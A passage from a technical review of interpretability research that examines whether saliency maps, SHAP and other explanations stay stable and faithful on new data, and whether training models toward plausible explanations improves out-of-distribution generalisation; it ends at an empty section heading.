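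The amount of training data also affects which latents a sparse autoencoder learns, but the usual quality score does not reveal this. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on little data with one trained on 500 million words and word fragments. Those trained on 50 million or fewer preserved the language model's predictions nearly as well. But for one design applied to Google's Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched the large run's at 5 million and 29% at 50 million. The paper's theory guarantees a match with unlimited data only if a single set of latents is best for the task. That condition fails for the axes on a plane, for example, because no single pair is best.

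Training many autoencoders to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that a single run contains most of the necessary information. They trained three autoencoders on the smallest Pythia model for each of three limits on the number of active latents. With a limit of 64, 64% of latents recurred in both other runs. With a limit of 128, 56% did. With a limit of 256, only 3% did, partly because most latents in those runs never became active.

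The researchers then fitted a simple classifier to six statistics, such as how often a latent is active and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. In the runs with 64 active latents, the classifier ranked a random stable latent above a random unstable one 87% of the time, compared with 61% using frequency alone. These figures exclude latents that recurred in only one of the two other runs, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

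The best single predictor of whether a latent recurred was crowding, the average similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbours in the same autoencoder. Crowded latents recurred more, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom in choosing directions. A crowded latent might have been matched to a neighbour of its true counterpart that passed the threshold, so they compared when matched latents were active. The typical correlation was 0.90 for the best match and at most 0.03 for the second best, so the matches were genuine.

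A classifier fitted to the smallest Pythia model worked almost as well on two larger ones, scoring 0.85 and 0.82. On GPT-2 it scored 0.77 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model, but did worse than chance without rescaling. All runs used the data in the same order, which probably makes latents easier to match. Lim and colleagues also note that two latents can respond to the same words without having the same role in the model's computation, so recurrence does not establish that the language model uses a latent. Establishing that requires an intervention, such as switching the latent off.

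### Explanations of predictions on new data

People who use an explanation to judge a model in a new setting may assume that the explanation method is as faithful there as on familiar data. In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) tested this assumption by training BERT, a language model, to classify reviews as positive or negative, and in some tasks also as neutral. They trained each model on one of six collections of reviews and tested it on that collection and two others. They compared five attribution methods with a baseline that scores words at random.

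Their measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. If ŷ is the predicted class, x the text and R the highlighted words, then

$$\text{Comp}=\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x\setminus R)\big),$$
$$\text{Suff}=1-\max\big(0,\;p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid R)\big).$$

Comprehensiveness is high if deleting the highlighted words makes the model less confident, and sufficiency is high if the model stays confident when given only those words. Chrysostomou and Aletras adjusted both measures for the model's output on a blank text and averaged them over explanations of different lengths.

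They expected both to fall on OOD text, but in many cases they rose. The table shows comprehensiveness for a model trained on Yelp reviews of businesses. SST contains sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. DeepLIFT's reference input is a blank text. Scaled attention multiplies each word's attention weight by the corresponding gradient. F1 measures how well the model classifies.

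| Test data | F1 | Random words | DeepLIFT | Scaled attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.34 |

DeepLIFT's faithfulness score rises from 0.16 to 0.21 and 0.23 on film reviews, but the score for random words rises just as much, so DeepLIFT's lead stays at 0.04. The model's confidence is probably easier to disturb on unfamiliar text, so deleting almost any words lowers it more. If so, the higher scores reflect the model's response to damaged text rather than better explanations.

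Chrysostomou and Aletras therefore recommend trusting a method on OOD text only if it beats the random baseline. Scaled attention did so in every comparison, but several other methods did not. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on reviews of groceries, random words scored 0.27, DeepLIFT 0.25 and plain attention 0.22. Beating the baseline is a minimum requirement, because the scores still depend on how the model behaves on altered text, and a different way of altering the words might favour a different method.

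The table also shows that explanations can remain faithful when a model transfers poorly. The model's F1 score fell by eight to ten points on film reviews, but DeepLIFT did no worse against the random baseline. An explanation can describe a mistaken prediction as accurately as a correct one. The experiment did not examine whether the model relied on the same kinds of words in Yelp and film reviews, which someone would need to know before applying an explanation of its Yelp predictions to films.

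Chrysostomou and Aletras also tested models in which one component selects some of the words and a classifier sees only those. On OOD text, these models performed comparably to models whose classifier reads the full text. The selected words serve as the explanation, and the classifier cannot have used any others. But the component that selects them reads the whole text, and the words do not show why it chose them.

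## How unstable explanations weaken a claim about new data

If the saliency maps of two near-identical X-rays with the same diagnosis highlight the lung in one and the shoulder in the other, either the classifier relied on different features in the two images, or the explanation method produced a difference that has little to do with how the classifier works. If the classifier relied on different features, that is evidence against transfer, because one of those features may be unrelated to the diagnosis at another hospital. If the method is noisy, the hospital's staff have learned little about whether the classifier will transfer. In both cases, they have less reason to expect good performance elsewhere than if both maps had highlighted the lung.

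The earlier example of the cloudy patch and the hospital tag shows how much accuracy a model can lose at a new site when its reasons vary between X-rays. A model that follows the patch on a random 70% of X-rays and the tag on the other 30% is 91.5% accurate in training. Its accuracy falls to 69% at the new site, where the patch is still right 90% of the time but the tag is right only 20% of the time. Someone who saw an explanation of only one X-ray from the 70% would not know that the model also uses the tag.

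It does no harm for a model to vary the features it uses, as long as they are all sound. A classifier that switched between two signs of disease, each right 90% of the time at every hospital, would still score 90%. Similarly, *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) found that, across 127 optimisation problems from software engineering, variation in the features models used was distinct from variation in the quality of the solutions they recommended. The study did not test transfer to new data, but it is a reason not to treat a change of features as a failure in itself.

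### Telling noise from varying reasons

The easiest check is to run the explanation method again on the same model and input. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* for classifiers of loan applicants, patients and incomes. SHAP estimates a feature's contribution by replacing its value with values from other people's records, in these experiments a random sample of 100. One classifier rejected a loan applicant with high confidence. One SHAP run ranked loan size, loan duration and existing credit lines highest, while another, with a different sample, ranked savings, the checking account and credit history highest. The model, the applicant and the decision were the same, so the difference came from the explanation method.

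That case was extreme for its dataset, which had about 1,000 records. With the same type of neural network, the feature that usually ranked first did so in 96% to 97% of runs on that dataset and on a small diabetes dataset, but in only 70% of runs on 45,000 records from another loan dataset.

Hwang and colleagues also kept SHAP's settings fixed and retrained the models from new random seeds. On the smaller datasets, retraining generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the sample did, but on the larger ones it changed them less. A developer therefore has to vary one source at a time to find out which is making the explanations unstable. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) similarly divides up the variation for boosted trees, models made of many small decision trees that each correct the errors of earlier ones. When the researchers explained only the best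 model from each run, model selection accounted for 40.6% of the variance in the scores and data sampling for 37.6%. Using several independently trained models made the explanations more stable, but such an explanation describes the group, so it may mislead a hospital that installs only one of the models.

Repeating a method does not reveal an error that is the same every time, but comparing its results with an exact calculation can, where one is feasible. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made this comparison for GPT-2 small in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, using sentences in which the model has to work out who receives something. They replaced the value passing along each connection between the model's components with the value from an altered sentence, and measured how much the output changed. They then compared these exact effects with a fast approximation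 based on gradients. The approximation added noise, but the exact effects also varied greatly from sentence to sentence, which estimation error cannot explain.

Even exact effects depend on which altered sentence supplies the replacement value, so some of the variation may come from the experimenters' choices. Méloux and colleagues also note that variance can be high because several sets of components explain the behaviour equally well. High variance doesn't prove this, since a model could use its components differently for different sentences.

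Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, look inside the model for evidence that its reasons have changed. They trained a small network to classify points in a plane and moved some of the points slightly. The predicted classes stayed the same, but for some points the network's internal activity came to resemble its activity for the other class. They argue that an explanation should change in such a case, and propose comparing its relative change with that of the internal activity:

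$$\max_{x'}\;\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e(x)-e(x')}{e(x)}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{a(x)-a(x')}{a(x)}\right\|,\;\epsilon\right)}$$

Here e(x) is the explanation of input x, a(x) is the activity in one layer, x′ is a nearby input with the same predicted class, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A high value means the explanation changed much more than the activity did, which makes noise in the explanation method a more likely cause. This is not conclusive evidence of noise, because a gradient can correctly jump when a single unit switches on.

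The most direct evidence comes from changing the highlighted regions. For the two X-rays, experimenters could replace the shoulder in both images with the shoulder from a healthy patient's X-ray. If the score for disease falls in only one image, the classifier relied on the shoulder more in that image. If it falls by the same amount in both, the maps exaggerated the difference. Experimenters should also replace the lung, and then both regions together, because replacing one region may change nothing if the other is enough for the diagnosis.

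### How much confidence remains

Bayes' rule gives the loss of confidence in numbers. Call a model sound if it relies on core features, and let E stand for a plausible explanation. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{sound}\mid E)}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{sound})}{P(\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{sound})}{P(E\mid \text{shortcut})}.$$

Suppose that half of all candidate models are sound and half use a shortcut, and that a method gives plausible explanations for 90% of the sound models and 20% of the others. A plausible explanation then raises the probability that a model is sound from 50% to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or 82%.

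Suppose the method is unstable, so its maps often highlight the lung for reasons unrelated to what the model relies on. If 60% of shortcut models receive a plausible explanation, the probability is only 60%. The table also includes an analyst who runs three independent methods and shows only the best-looking result, and a method whose maps look equally good for every model.

| What the reader sees | Rate in sound models | Rate in shortcut models | Probability that the model is sound |
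|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible explanation, stable method | 90% | 20% | 82% |
| Plausible explanation, unstable method | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Best of three independent methods | 99.9% | 48.8% | 67% |
| Method that suits every model | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The chance that at least one of three explanations is plausible is 1 − 0.1³ for a sound model and 1 − 0.8³ for a shortcut model. A reader who does not know about the discarded results would put the probability that the model is sound at 82% instead of 67%. The error is much larger if only one of the three explanations was plausible. This happens for 2.7% of sound models and 38.4% of shortcut models, so the probability that the model is sound is then about 7%. Elangovan and Ting warn of the same kind of selective reporting when developers choose the method that makes their network's explanations look most stable.

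In all of these examples, instability moves the probability that a model with a plausible explanation is sound back towards the 50% that people started with, but not below it. If the method is completely uninformative, the probability stays at 50%. It would fall below 50% if unstable explanations were more common among shortcut models than among sound ones. For instance, if 60% of shortcut models and 30% of sound ones had unstable explanations, finding one would lower the probability to 33%. A developer could estimate those rates by training models with and without a planted shortcut, but would have to assume that the rates also apply to shortcuts that nobody planted.

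### Two features with nearly equal weight

These calculations treat an explanation as simply plausible or implausible. In practice, a method often gives high scores to both a core feature and a spurious one, and a forecast about new data can depend on which ranks first. Let the X-ray classifier compute

$$s = 1.1\,p + 1.0\,t,$$

where p is +1 if the lung has a cloudy patch and −1 if not, t is +1 or −1 depending on the tag, and the model diagnoses disease when s is positive. Whenever the two features disagree, the patch outweighs the tag by 0.1. The model therefore gives the same diagnoses as one that looks only at the patch, and it scores 90% at both hospitals. Yet with a baseline of zero for both features, the patch receives only 52% of the total attribution and the tag 48%.

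If a method's scores are off by just 0.06 in opposite directions, the patch gets 1.04 and the tag 1.06. Somebody who assumes the model follows the top-ranked feature would then forecast 20% accuracy at the new site instead of 90%. In this example they could catch the mistake from the training accuracy, since a model that followed the tag would score 95% in training rather than 90%, but they couldn't if both features matched the label equally often in the training data.

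Random error has the same effect. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the method ranks the tag first in 24% of runs. With a standard deviation of 0.05, it does so in 8%. Conti and colleagues measure how well the scores of two features separate across runs. For normally distributed scores with the same standard deviation σ, whose true values differ by Δ, their measure is

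$$d=\frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma},$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function. It is 0 when the two distributions coincide and approaches 1 as they separate. For the patch and the tag it is 0.55 with the larger error and 0.81 with the smaller one. In simulations, when Conti and colleagues fitted more features into the same range of importance, fewer of the top ranks remained reliable.

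Near ties may explain much of the instability that Hwang and colleagues observed, because small changes in scores that are close together can reorder a list. Almost no pair of runs differed by more than the study's benchmark for noisy scores when compared by the overall distance between explanations. But on the larger loan dataset, the top three features differed by more than the benchmark for noisy rankings in 10% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and how the researchers sampled the records. Confident predictions also showed this instability.

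Averaging over runs reduces random error but not error that every run shares. Over 25 runs, a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02, and the chance of ranking the tag first falls to about 1 in 5,000. Hwang and colleagues made SHAP far more repeatable by summarising the background records as a small number of clusters. On the larger loan dataset, however, in 78% to 90% of comparisons, the resulting top three features differed from those of a run with all the records by more than the benchmark. Clustering changes what SHAP calculates, so this difference may not be an error in the usual sense, but a user who wanted the explanation for the full data would consistently get a different one.

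A near tie can also be a real weakness in the model. Suppose the scanner at another hospital makes cloudy patches 10% fainter, so that p is +0.9 or −0.9 there. The patch contributes 0.99 and the tag still contributes 1.0, so the model follows the tag whenever they disagree. If the tags there are as misleading as at the new site, its accuracy falls from 90% to 20%. Even perfectly accurate explanations from the training hospital could have led people to expect 90%. Developers could find this weakness by testing the model on images in which the patch and the tag disagree, and gradually fading the patch.

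### Deliberate attacks and ordinary changes

Much of the evidence that explanations are fragile comes from deliberate attacks, but images from a new hospital will not have been altered to disrupt a saliency map. It is therefore fair to object to conclusions about transfer that rest on attacks alone. Ghorbani and colleagues showed that a small change to an image can move the focus of its map from a truck to a cloud, but not how often people will come across such misleading maps, so their attacks cannot be used to estimate a rate like the 60% in the calculation above.

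But explanations also change when nobody attacks them. Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP on the same inputs and model, and the top-ranked feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons on the larger loan dataset. A new hospital's images may also differ from the old ones by far more than an attacker's invisible change. A different scanner, for example, can alter the brightness and sharpness of the whole image. Such a change is not aimed at the explanation, but it is larger than the small changes for which anyone has tested or certified the explanation.

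The objection suggests a better test. Developers could explain the model's diagnoses for X-rays of the same patients from two scanners, or at several realistic exposures, and count how often the highlighted region moves although the diagnosis stays the same. That would estimate how unstable the explanations are under the changes developers expect. They can run this test without labels from the new hospital, as long as they know how its images will differ.

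### Stable explanations that ignore the model

Instability weakens an explanation, but choosing a method because it is stable can also mislead. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3 with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing the network had learned was left. A method that describes what a network has learned should then give a different map.

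The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM++, changed when the network's weights were replaced with random ones. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same maps however much of the network had random weights. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had random weights, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the class, were soon unrelated to the original signs. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so the bird's shape can appear in the map even if the gradients are random.

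In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. When one classified a handwritten digit, the map from guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, as a viewer would expect from a network that had learned to recognise digits.

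Some of these maps look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no trained model. In a network with one convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole image, this happens because the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. The pattern of active units is constant within a uniform area and changes where the brightness changes, so the map traces the edges. Since objects have edges, the map can easily look like a sensible explanation. It would also be very stable when developers retrain the model, but it would not help distinguish a sound model from one that relies on a shortcut. This case is the last row of the table of probabilities, where confidence stays at 50%.

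Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images may have produced some of these results. If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, a good map for a trained network and a map for a random one may both highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which a good map for the trained network should differ from the map for a random one. In one task, each picture combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, taken from two groups of objects. The label depended only on the object from one of the groups. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but both objects for a random one.

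Guided backpropagation therefore responds to the model in some tasks, so the 2018 results do not justify rejecting it everywhere. Its users still have little reason for reassurance, though, because in the chest X-rays of Sun and colleagues it highlighted even marks that were absent from training. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad, since plain gradients and guided backpropagation both pass the test on their tasks.

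### Checking the explanation method

The need for such tests creates what Grote and colleagues call a second-order problem. People use an explanation method because they do not know whether a model is reliable, but the method, which often involves another model, may be unreliable too. They then need to check the method, and to know whether that check is reliable.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives an example of a noisy check. Researchers score automatically generated descriptions of what parts of a language model respond to, using passages of text they have set aside. When they drew different passages, the descriptions for Pythia-160M hardly changed, with an average similarity of 0.89 out of 1, but the scores changed so much that those from two scoring methods did not consistently separate good descriptions from bad ones. Comparing the descriptions would not have revealed this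 instability, because it came from the passages used for scoring.

Grote and colleagues also consider the reliabilist reply that a model's internal workings may be a "red herring", which would make explanations at most an extra plausibility check. This reply removes the second-order problem for a hospital with enough labelled cases of its own, but not for one that relies on explanations because it has no such cases.

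Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose criteria for this situation, where nobody has a correct explanation for comparison. Each method must first be robust by itself, giving similar explanations in similar cases and different explanations in different ones. Let z_i be an input together with the model's output, X(z_i) its explanation, and d′ and d measures of distance between cases and between explanations. Then the requirements are

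$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)<\delta,$$
$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon' \;\Rightarrow\; d\big(X(z_i),X(z_j)\big)>\delta',$$

with tolerances ε, δ, ε′ and δ′ that depend on the context. Schuster and Boge state the same requirements for pairs of models. They also allow exceptions, since clearly different cases can sometimes deserve the same explanation. The attacks on saliency maps are failures to give similar explanations in similar cases, and the maps that survive random weights are failures to give different explanations for different models.

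When several methods have passed, they should agree with one another about the same case:

$$d\big(X(z),\,\varphi(\hat X(z))\big)<\varepsilon,$$

where X̂ is another method's explanation and φ converts it into a comparable form, for instance by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The methods must have the same purpose, and they must not also agree when the cases are clearly different.

The weak point is the measure of similarity. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the distributions of two models' outputs, though they accept that some comparisons must also consider the models' structure. If a classifier that relies on the lung and one that relies on the tag agreed on all available X-rays, a comparison of outputs would count them as similar, and a faithful explanation method would fail the test because it explained them differently. Developers could solve this by adding images in which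 the lung and the tag indicate different diagnoses, but only if they already suspected that a classifier might rely on the tag.

### When agreement restores confidence

The requirement that methods agree reflects a widespread view that agreement makes up for the instability of any single method. At the rates in the earlier example, three independent methods would all give plausible explanations for 72.9% of sound models and 0.8% of shortcut models. Three plausible explanations would then raise the probability that a model is sound to 99%, compared with 82% for one.

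That figure depends on the methods failing independently. If they always fail together, the second and third add nothing, and the probability stays at 82%. Suppose all three methods give plausible explanations for the same 10% of shortcut models, for example because the shortcut is a difference in sharpness within the lung, which no heatmap can distinguish from disease. If each method still gives plausible explanations for 20% of shortcut models overall, and the remaining failures are independent, three plausible explanations raise the probability to 88%. Any number of methods with this shared weakness could do no better than a single test that missed 10% of shortcut models.

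Related methods can also agree by construction. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies a Grad-CAM map by the map from guided backpropagation, which helps explain why neither guided method's output changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network. Anyone relying on those two methods would have found stable, matching explanations of a network that had learned nothing. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency does not ensure correctness. They leave the question of how often methods that meet their criteria are right to experiments where the correct explanation is known.

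## Whether models with more plausible explanations generalise better

If a plausible explanation is a good reason to expect a model to transfer, models with more plausible explanations should usually do better on new data. Some researchers test this by training models to give explanations that people approve of and then measuring OOD accuracy, while others compare models that are already trained. Training on explanations often raises OOD accuracy, but in most of these experiments the gain has little to do with how plausible the explanations became.

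### Penalising reliance on marked features

The gradient penalty that Ross and colleagues introduced is one of three terms in the loss that their training minimises:

$$-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\log \hat y_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 P \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

In the first term, y_nk is 1 if training example n belongs to class k and 0 otherwise, so the term is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. P penalises gradients at the parts of the input an annotator marked as irrelevant. The third term sums the squares of the network's weights θ_i, a standard way to discourage extreme weights. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

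The loss doesn't reward large gradients on relevant parts, because those gradients can be close to zero when the network is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

Marking the grey squares in the corners of the handwritten digit images as irrelevant raised accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. These are ideal conditions for the method because the shortcut occupied a few known pixels that contained nothing useful.

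Even here, a developer would have trouble choosing λ₁. Validation images from the training distribution contain the same squares, so accuracy on them doesn't show which value works best on new data. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equal.

They also tried training without annotations. They trained one network, marked the pixels where its gradients were largest, and trained a second network to avoid those pixels. On the digits, this recovered the lost accuracy. A developer would have two networks that do well on familiar data, and would still need an expert or some OOD data to choose between them.

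### Expert masks on chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this kind of training on more realistic data in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Their results made them doubt their initial belief that saliency maps can show whether a model has learned a shortcut.

One task was to detect an enlarged heart in X-rays from two collections. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from the first collection, but only 10% did in the test data. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks trained on these collections had often relied on patients' shoulders. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. This correlated with disease in training, and the correlation was again reversed in the test data. The masks were boxes that experts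 had drawn around the signs of pneumonia.

Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training with five methods that use the masks:

- **Masked images** trains on X-rays in which the pixels outside the mask have been shuffled.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal activity on an X-ray and on its shuffled copy.
- **Adversarial training** uses a second network that tries to tell the two kinds of activity apart, and trains the classifier to prevent it.
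- **GradMask** penalises the gradient, outside the mask, of the difference between the two class scores.
- The fifth method is the loss of Ross and colleagues.

They trained ten networks with each method. To measure plausibility, they selected as many of the highest-scoring pixels as the mask contained and computed the intersection over union of the selected pixels and the mask. The table gives the average test AUC and this overlap for plain gradients.

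| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, overlap | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked images | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Loss of Ross and colleagues | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The ordinary pneumonia network's AUC of 0.20 is far worse than guessing, which means it relied mostly on the view. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, but its maps overlapped with the experts' boxes slightly less than the ordinary network's did. The overlap was also lower with integrated gradients and with occlusion, which blanks out one region at a time. GradMask produced the most plausible maps for pneumonia, but its AUC was no better than chance. In the heart task, training on masked images gave the highest AUC without making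 the gradient maps more plausible.

The loss proposed by Ross and colleagues did not help in either task. One possible reason is that, with two classes, its penalty contains a factor that GradMask's does not, (1 − 2p)², where p is the predicted probability of disease. The penalty is therefore almost zero for images where p is near 0.5.

Viviano and colleagues infer that the cause of poor generalisation may not always be tied to a particular place in the image, and they now doubt that saliency maps can diagnose it. Their data support the first point. In the pneumonia training set, the average X-rays of sick and healthy patients differed in the shoulders and torso as well as the lungs, so a box around diseased tissue could still contain signs of the X-ray view. A network could rely on those signs and still produce a plausible map. Plausibility and accuracy did rise together when they ran the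 same comparison on artificial images, in which the shortcut was a small box in a corner, well away from the crosses that the network had to count.

The results may have other explanations. The maps may not be faithful. Networks trained on masked images had never seen normal pixels outside the mask, so their maps may reflect how they react to unfamiliar input. The samples were also small and the shifts extreme. Viviano and colleagues want tests in other settings before anyone concludes that plausibility and generalisation are unrelated.

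The experiment also makes mask training look more practical than it is. The researchers chose each method's settings using validation images in which the correlation was already reversed, which a developer with no data from the new setting could not do. When the training data contained no such correlation, most of the methods did slightly or considerably worse than ordinary training. ActDiff, for example, reduced the AUC for detecting enlarged hearts from 0.93 to 0.63.

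### Plausible explanations that are also faithful

If many of the explanations are unfaithful, we would expect a weak link between plausibility and accuracy. *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) examined this for models that answer questions about images, such as "What color are the cat's eyes?" People or software had marked the regions that matter for each question.

Their method trains the model to meet four goals besides answering correctly. The model should give the right answer when given only the marked regions, be uncertain when given only the unmarked regions, assign the unmarked regions low attribution scores, and produce attributions that match the annotations. For the OOD test, they changed the mix of question types to make patterns learned from question wording less useful.

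The table shows results for one model on computer-generated scenes. Plausibility is the rank correlation between the model's attributions and the annotations, multiplied by 100.

| Added goal | OOD accuracy | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 28.8 |
| Uncertain without the marked regions | 38.3% | 8.6 |
| Correct from the marked regions alone | 40.9% | 16.3 |
| Attributions match the annotations | 41.6% | 37.2 |
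| All four | 43.8% | 22.7 |

The most accurate model had less plausible explanations than the ordinarily trained one, but the annotations did matter. Earlier researchers had found that similar methods improved accuracy just as much with random annotations, which suggests that the extra training goals helped for some reason unrelated to what the annotations showed. When Ying and colleagues used random annotations, however, OOD accuracy fell to 33.3%, below that of ordinary training. Information about the right regions can therefore improve a model without making its attributions look right.

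They then sorted four million individual answers, both in-distribution and OOD, by how faithful the explanation was, using comprehensiveness and sufficiency as Chrysostomou and Aletras did for text. Among the most faithfully explained answers, their fitted curve gives an answer about a 90% chance of being correct when its explanation matches the annotation perfectly, and about 12.5% when it is as different as possible. Among the least faithfully explained answers, plausibility had practically no relationship with correctness.

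This is the clearest evidence that an explanation's plausibility is of little use unless the explanation is faithful. But it concerns single answers, and a hospital choosing a model needs to know how accurate it will be overall. Across models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. Familiar and new data were also pooled, so it is unclear how strong the relationship is on new data alone. Some of the relationship may come from the questions, since an easy question can lead to both a correct answer and an obvious region to highlight.

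### Training for consistent explanations

Stable explanations might be a better goal than plausible ones, and they need no annotations. Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, trained image classifiers to give consistent explanations across several sources of data. They took two images x and x′ with the same label but from different sources and blended them in proportions τ and 1 − τ. The explanation of the blended image should then equal the same blend of the two separate explanations:

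$$e\big(\tau x+(1-\tau)x'\big)\;\approx\;\tau\,e(x)+(1-\tau)\,e(x')$$

Training penalised any difference between the two sides. A map that spread its scores evenly over every image would trivially avoid this penalty, so a second penalty kept the total size of the scores small.

The main test used Terra Incognita, a collection of about 11,000 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras at four locations. The researchers trained models on three locations and tested them on the fourth, holding out each location in turn. Average accuracy was 53.0%, compared with 46.1% for ordinary training. On VLCS, which combines four older photograph collections, average accuracy rose from 77.5% to 79.5%.

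Li and colleagues conclude that robust explanations improve generalisation. The gain in accuracy may well be real, but they took the figures for ordinary training from an earlier benchmark study, so differences in setup could account for part of it. Their results give weaker support for the claim that consistent explanations caused the gain.

On Terra Incognita, an older method that trains for consistent explanations reduced the measured inconsistency by about 61% compared with ordinary training and reached 47.8% accuracy. Mixup, which trains on blends of images and labels and ignores explanations, reduced inconsistency by only 2% but reached 47.9% accuracy.

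The researchers also removed one penalty at a time, using one of the VLCS collections as the test set. Ordinary training reached 74.6% accuracy. With only the consistency penalty, accuracy rose to 78.1%, although inconsistency fell by only 9%. With only the size penalty, accuracy dropped to 71.2% and inconsistency fell by 64%, probably because all the explanation scores were small. The full method reached 80.2%, with inconsistency 23% lower than in ordinary training.

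So the variant with the most consistent explanations was the least accurate. This comparison is somewhat uncertain, because elsewhere the paper reports a much lower inconsistency for the full method on the same collection, which would make it both the most consistent and the most accurate. But the consistency penalty alone improved accuracy while hardly changing consistency. The penalty may have helped by making the network smoother, or in some other way unrelated to the features the network uses. A control with deliberately mismatched explanations, like the random annotations in the question-answering study, would help to separate these possibilities.

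Consistency also doesn't rule out a shortcut that every source shares, such as darkness if all the cameras photographed one species mainly at night.

### Training on highlighted words

For text, researchers can check whether training changed what the model relies on or only the output of one explanation method. In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) trained language models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, penalising differences between the words that people had highlighted and the output of one attribution method. They then explained the same models with other methods not used in training.

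They trained with two methods based on attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each word when it processes another. The first method uses only the top layer, and the second, called rollout, combines all the layers. In some runs they simply added the penalty to the usual loss. In others they enforced a strict limit b on it:

$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{class}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b,$$

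where L_class measures classification errors, L_expl measures disagreement with the highlighted words, and b is close to the lowest disagreement the model can reach. The table gives the average F1 score on four OOD collections of reviews, over 15 runs. Plausibility is an AUC in per cent, measured on reviews like those in training. The last column uses DecompX, which follows each word's contribution through the whole network and was never used for training.

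| Training | OOD F1 | Plausibility, method used in training | Plausibility, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1 | – | 57.5 |
| Top layer, penalty | 91.0 | 78.6 | 57.8 |
| Rollout, penalty | 90.9 | 28.7 | 57.4 |
| Top layer, strict limit | 89.8 | 87.6 | 56.8 |
| Rollout, strict limit | 88.1 | 89.1 | 81.3 |

With the top-layer penalty, plausibility rose from 35.6 to 78.6 when measured by top-layer attention but barely changed when measured by DecompX. The model had learned to attend to the highlighted words in its top layer, while its lower layers processed the input much as before. Someone who looked only at the attention weights would have thought that the model now relied on those words. With the rollout penalty, even plausibility measured by rollout hardly changed from its value of 27.9 after ordinary training, yet OOD performance improved by nearly as much as with the top-layer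 penalty.

Explanations became more plausible under every attribution method only with a strict limit on a method that covers the whole network, and those models did worse on new reviews. A strict limit on gradient × input reduced the average OOD score to 82.0. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that greater reliance on plausible words does not seem to explain the improvements. Part of the improvement came from fewer runs generalising badly.

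The strictly limited models also did worse on familiar reviews, so the highlighted words probably left out useful information. In "not worth the price", for example, an annotator might highlight "worth" and miss "not". This resembles Nastl and Hardt's finding on causal features, that restricting a model to approved features can remove more useful information than misleading information. The experiment covers one language model and one task. A limit between the penalty and the strict version might work better.

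### Ranking models that are already trained

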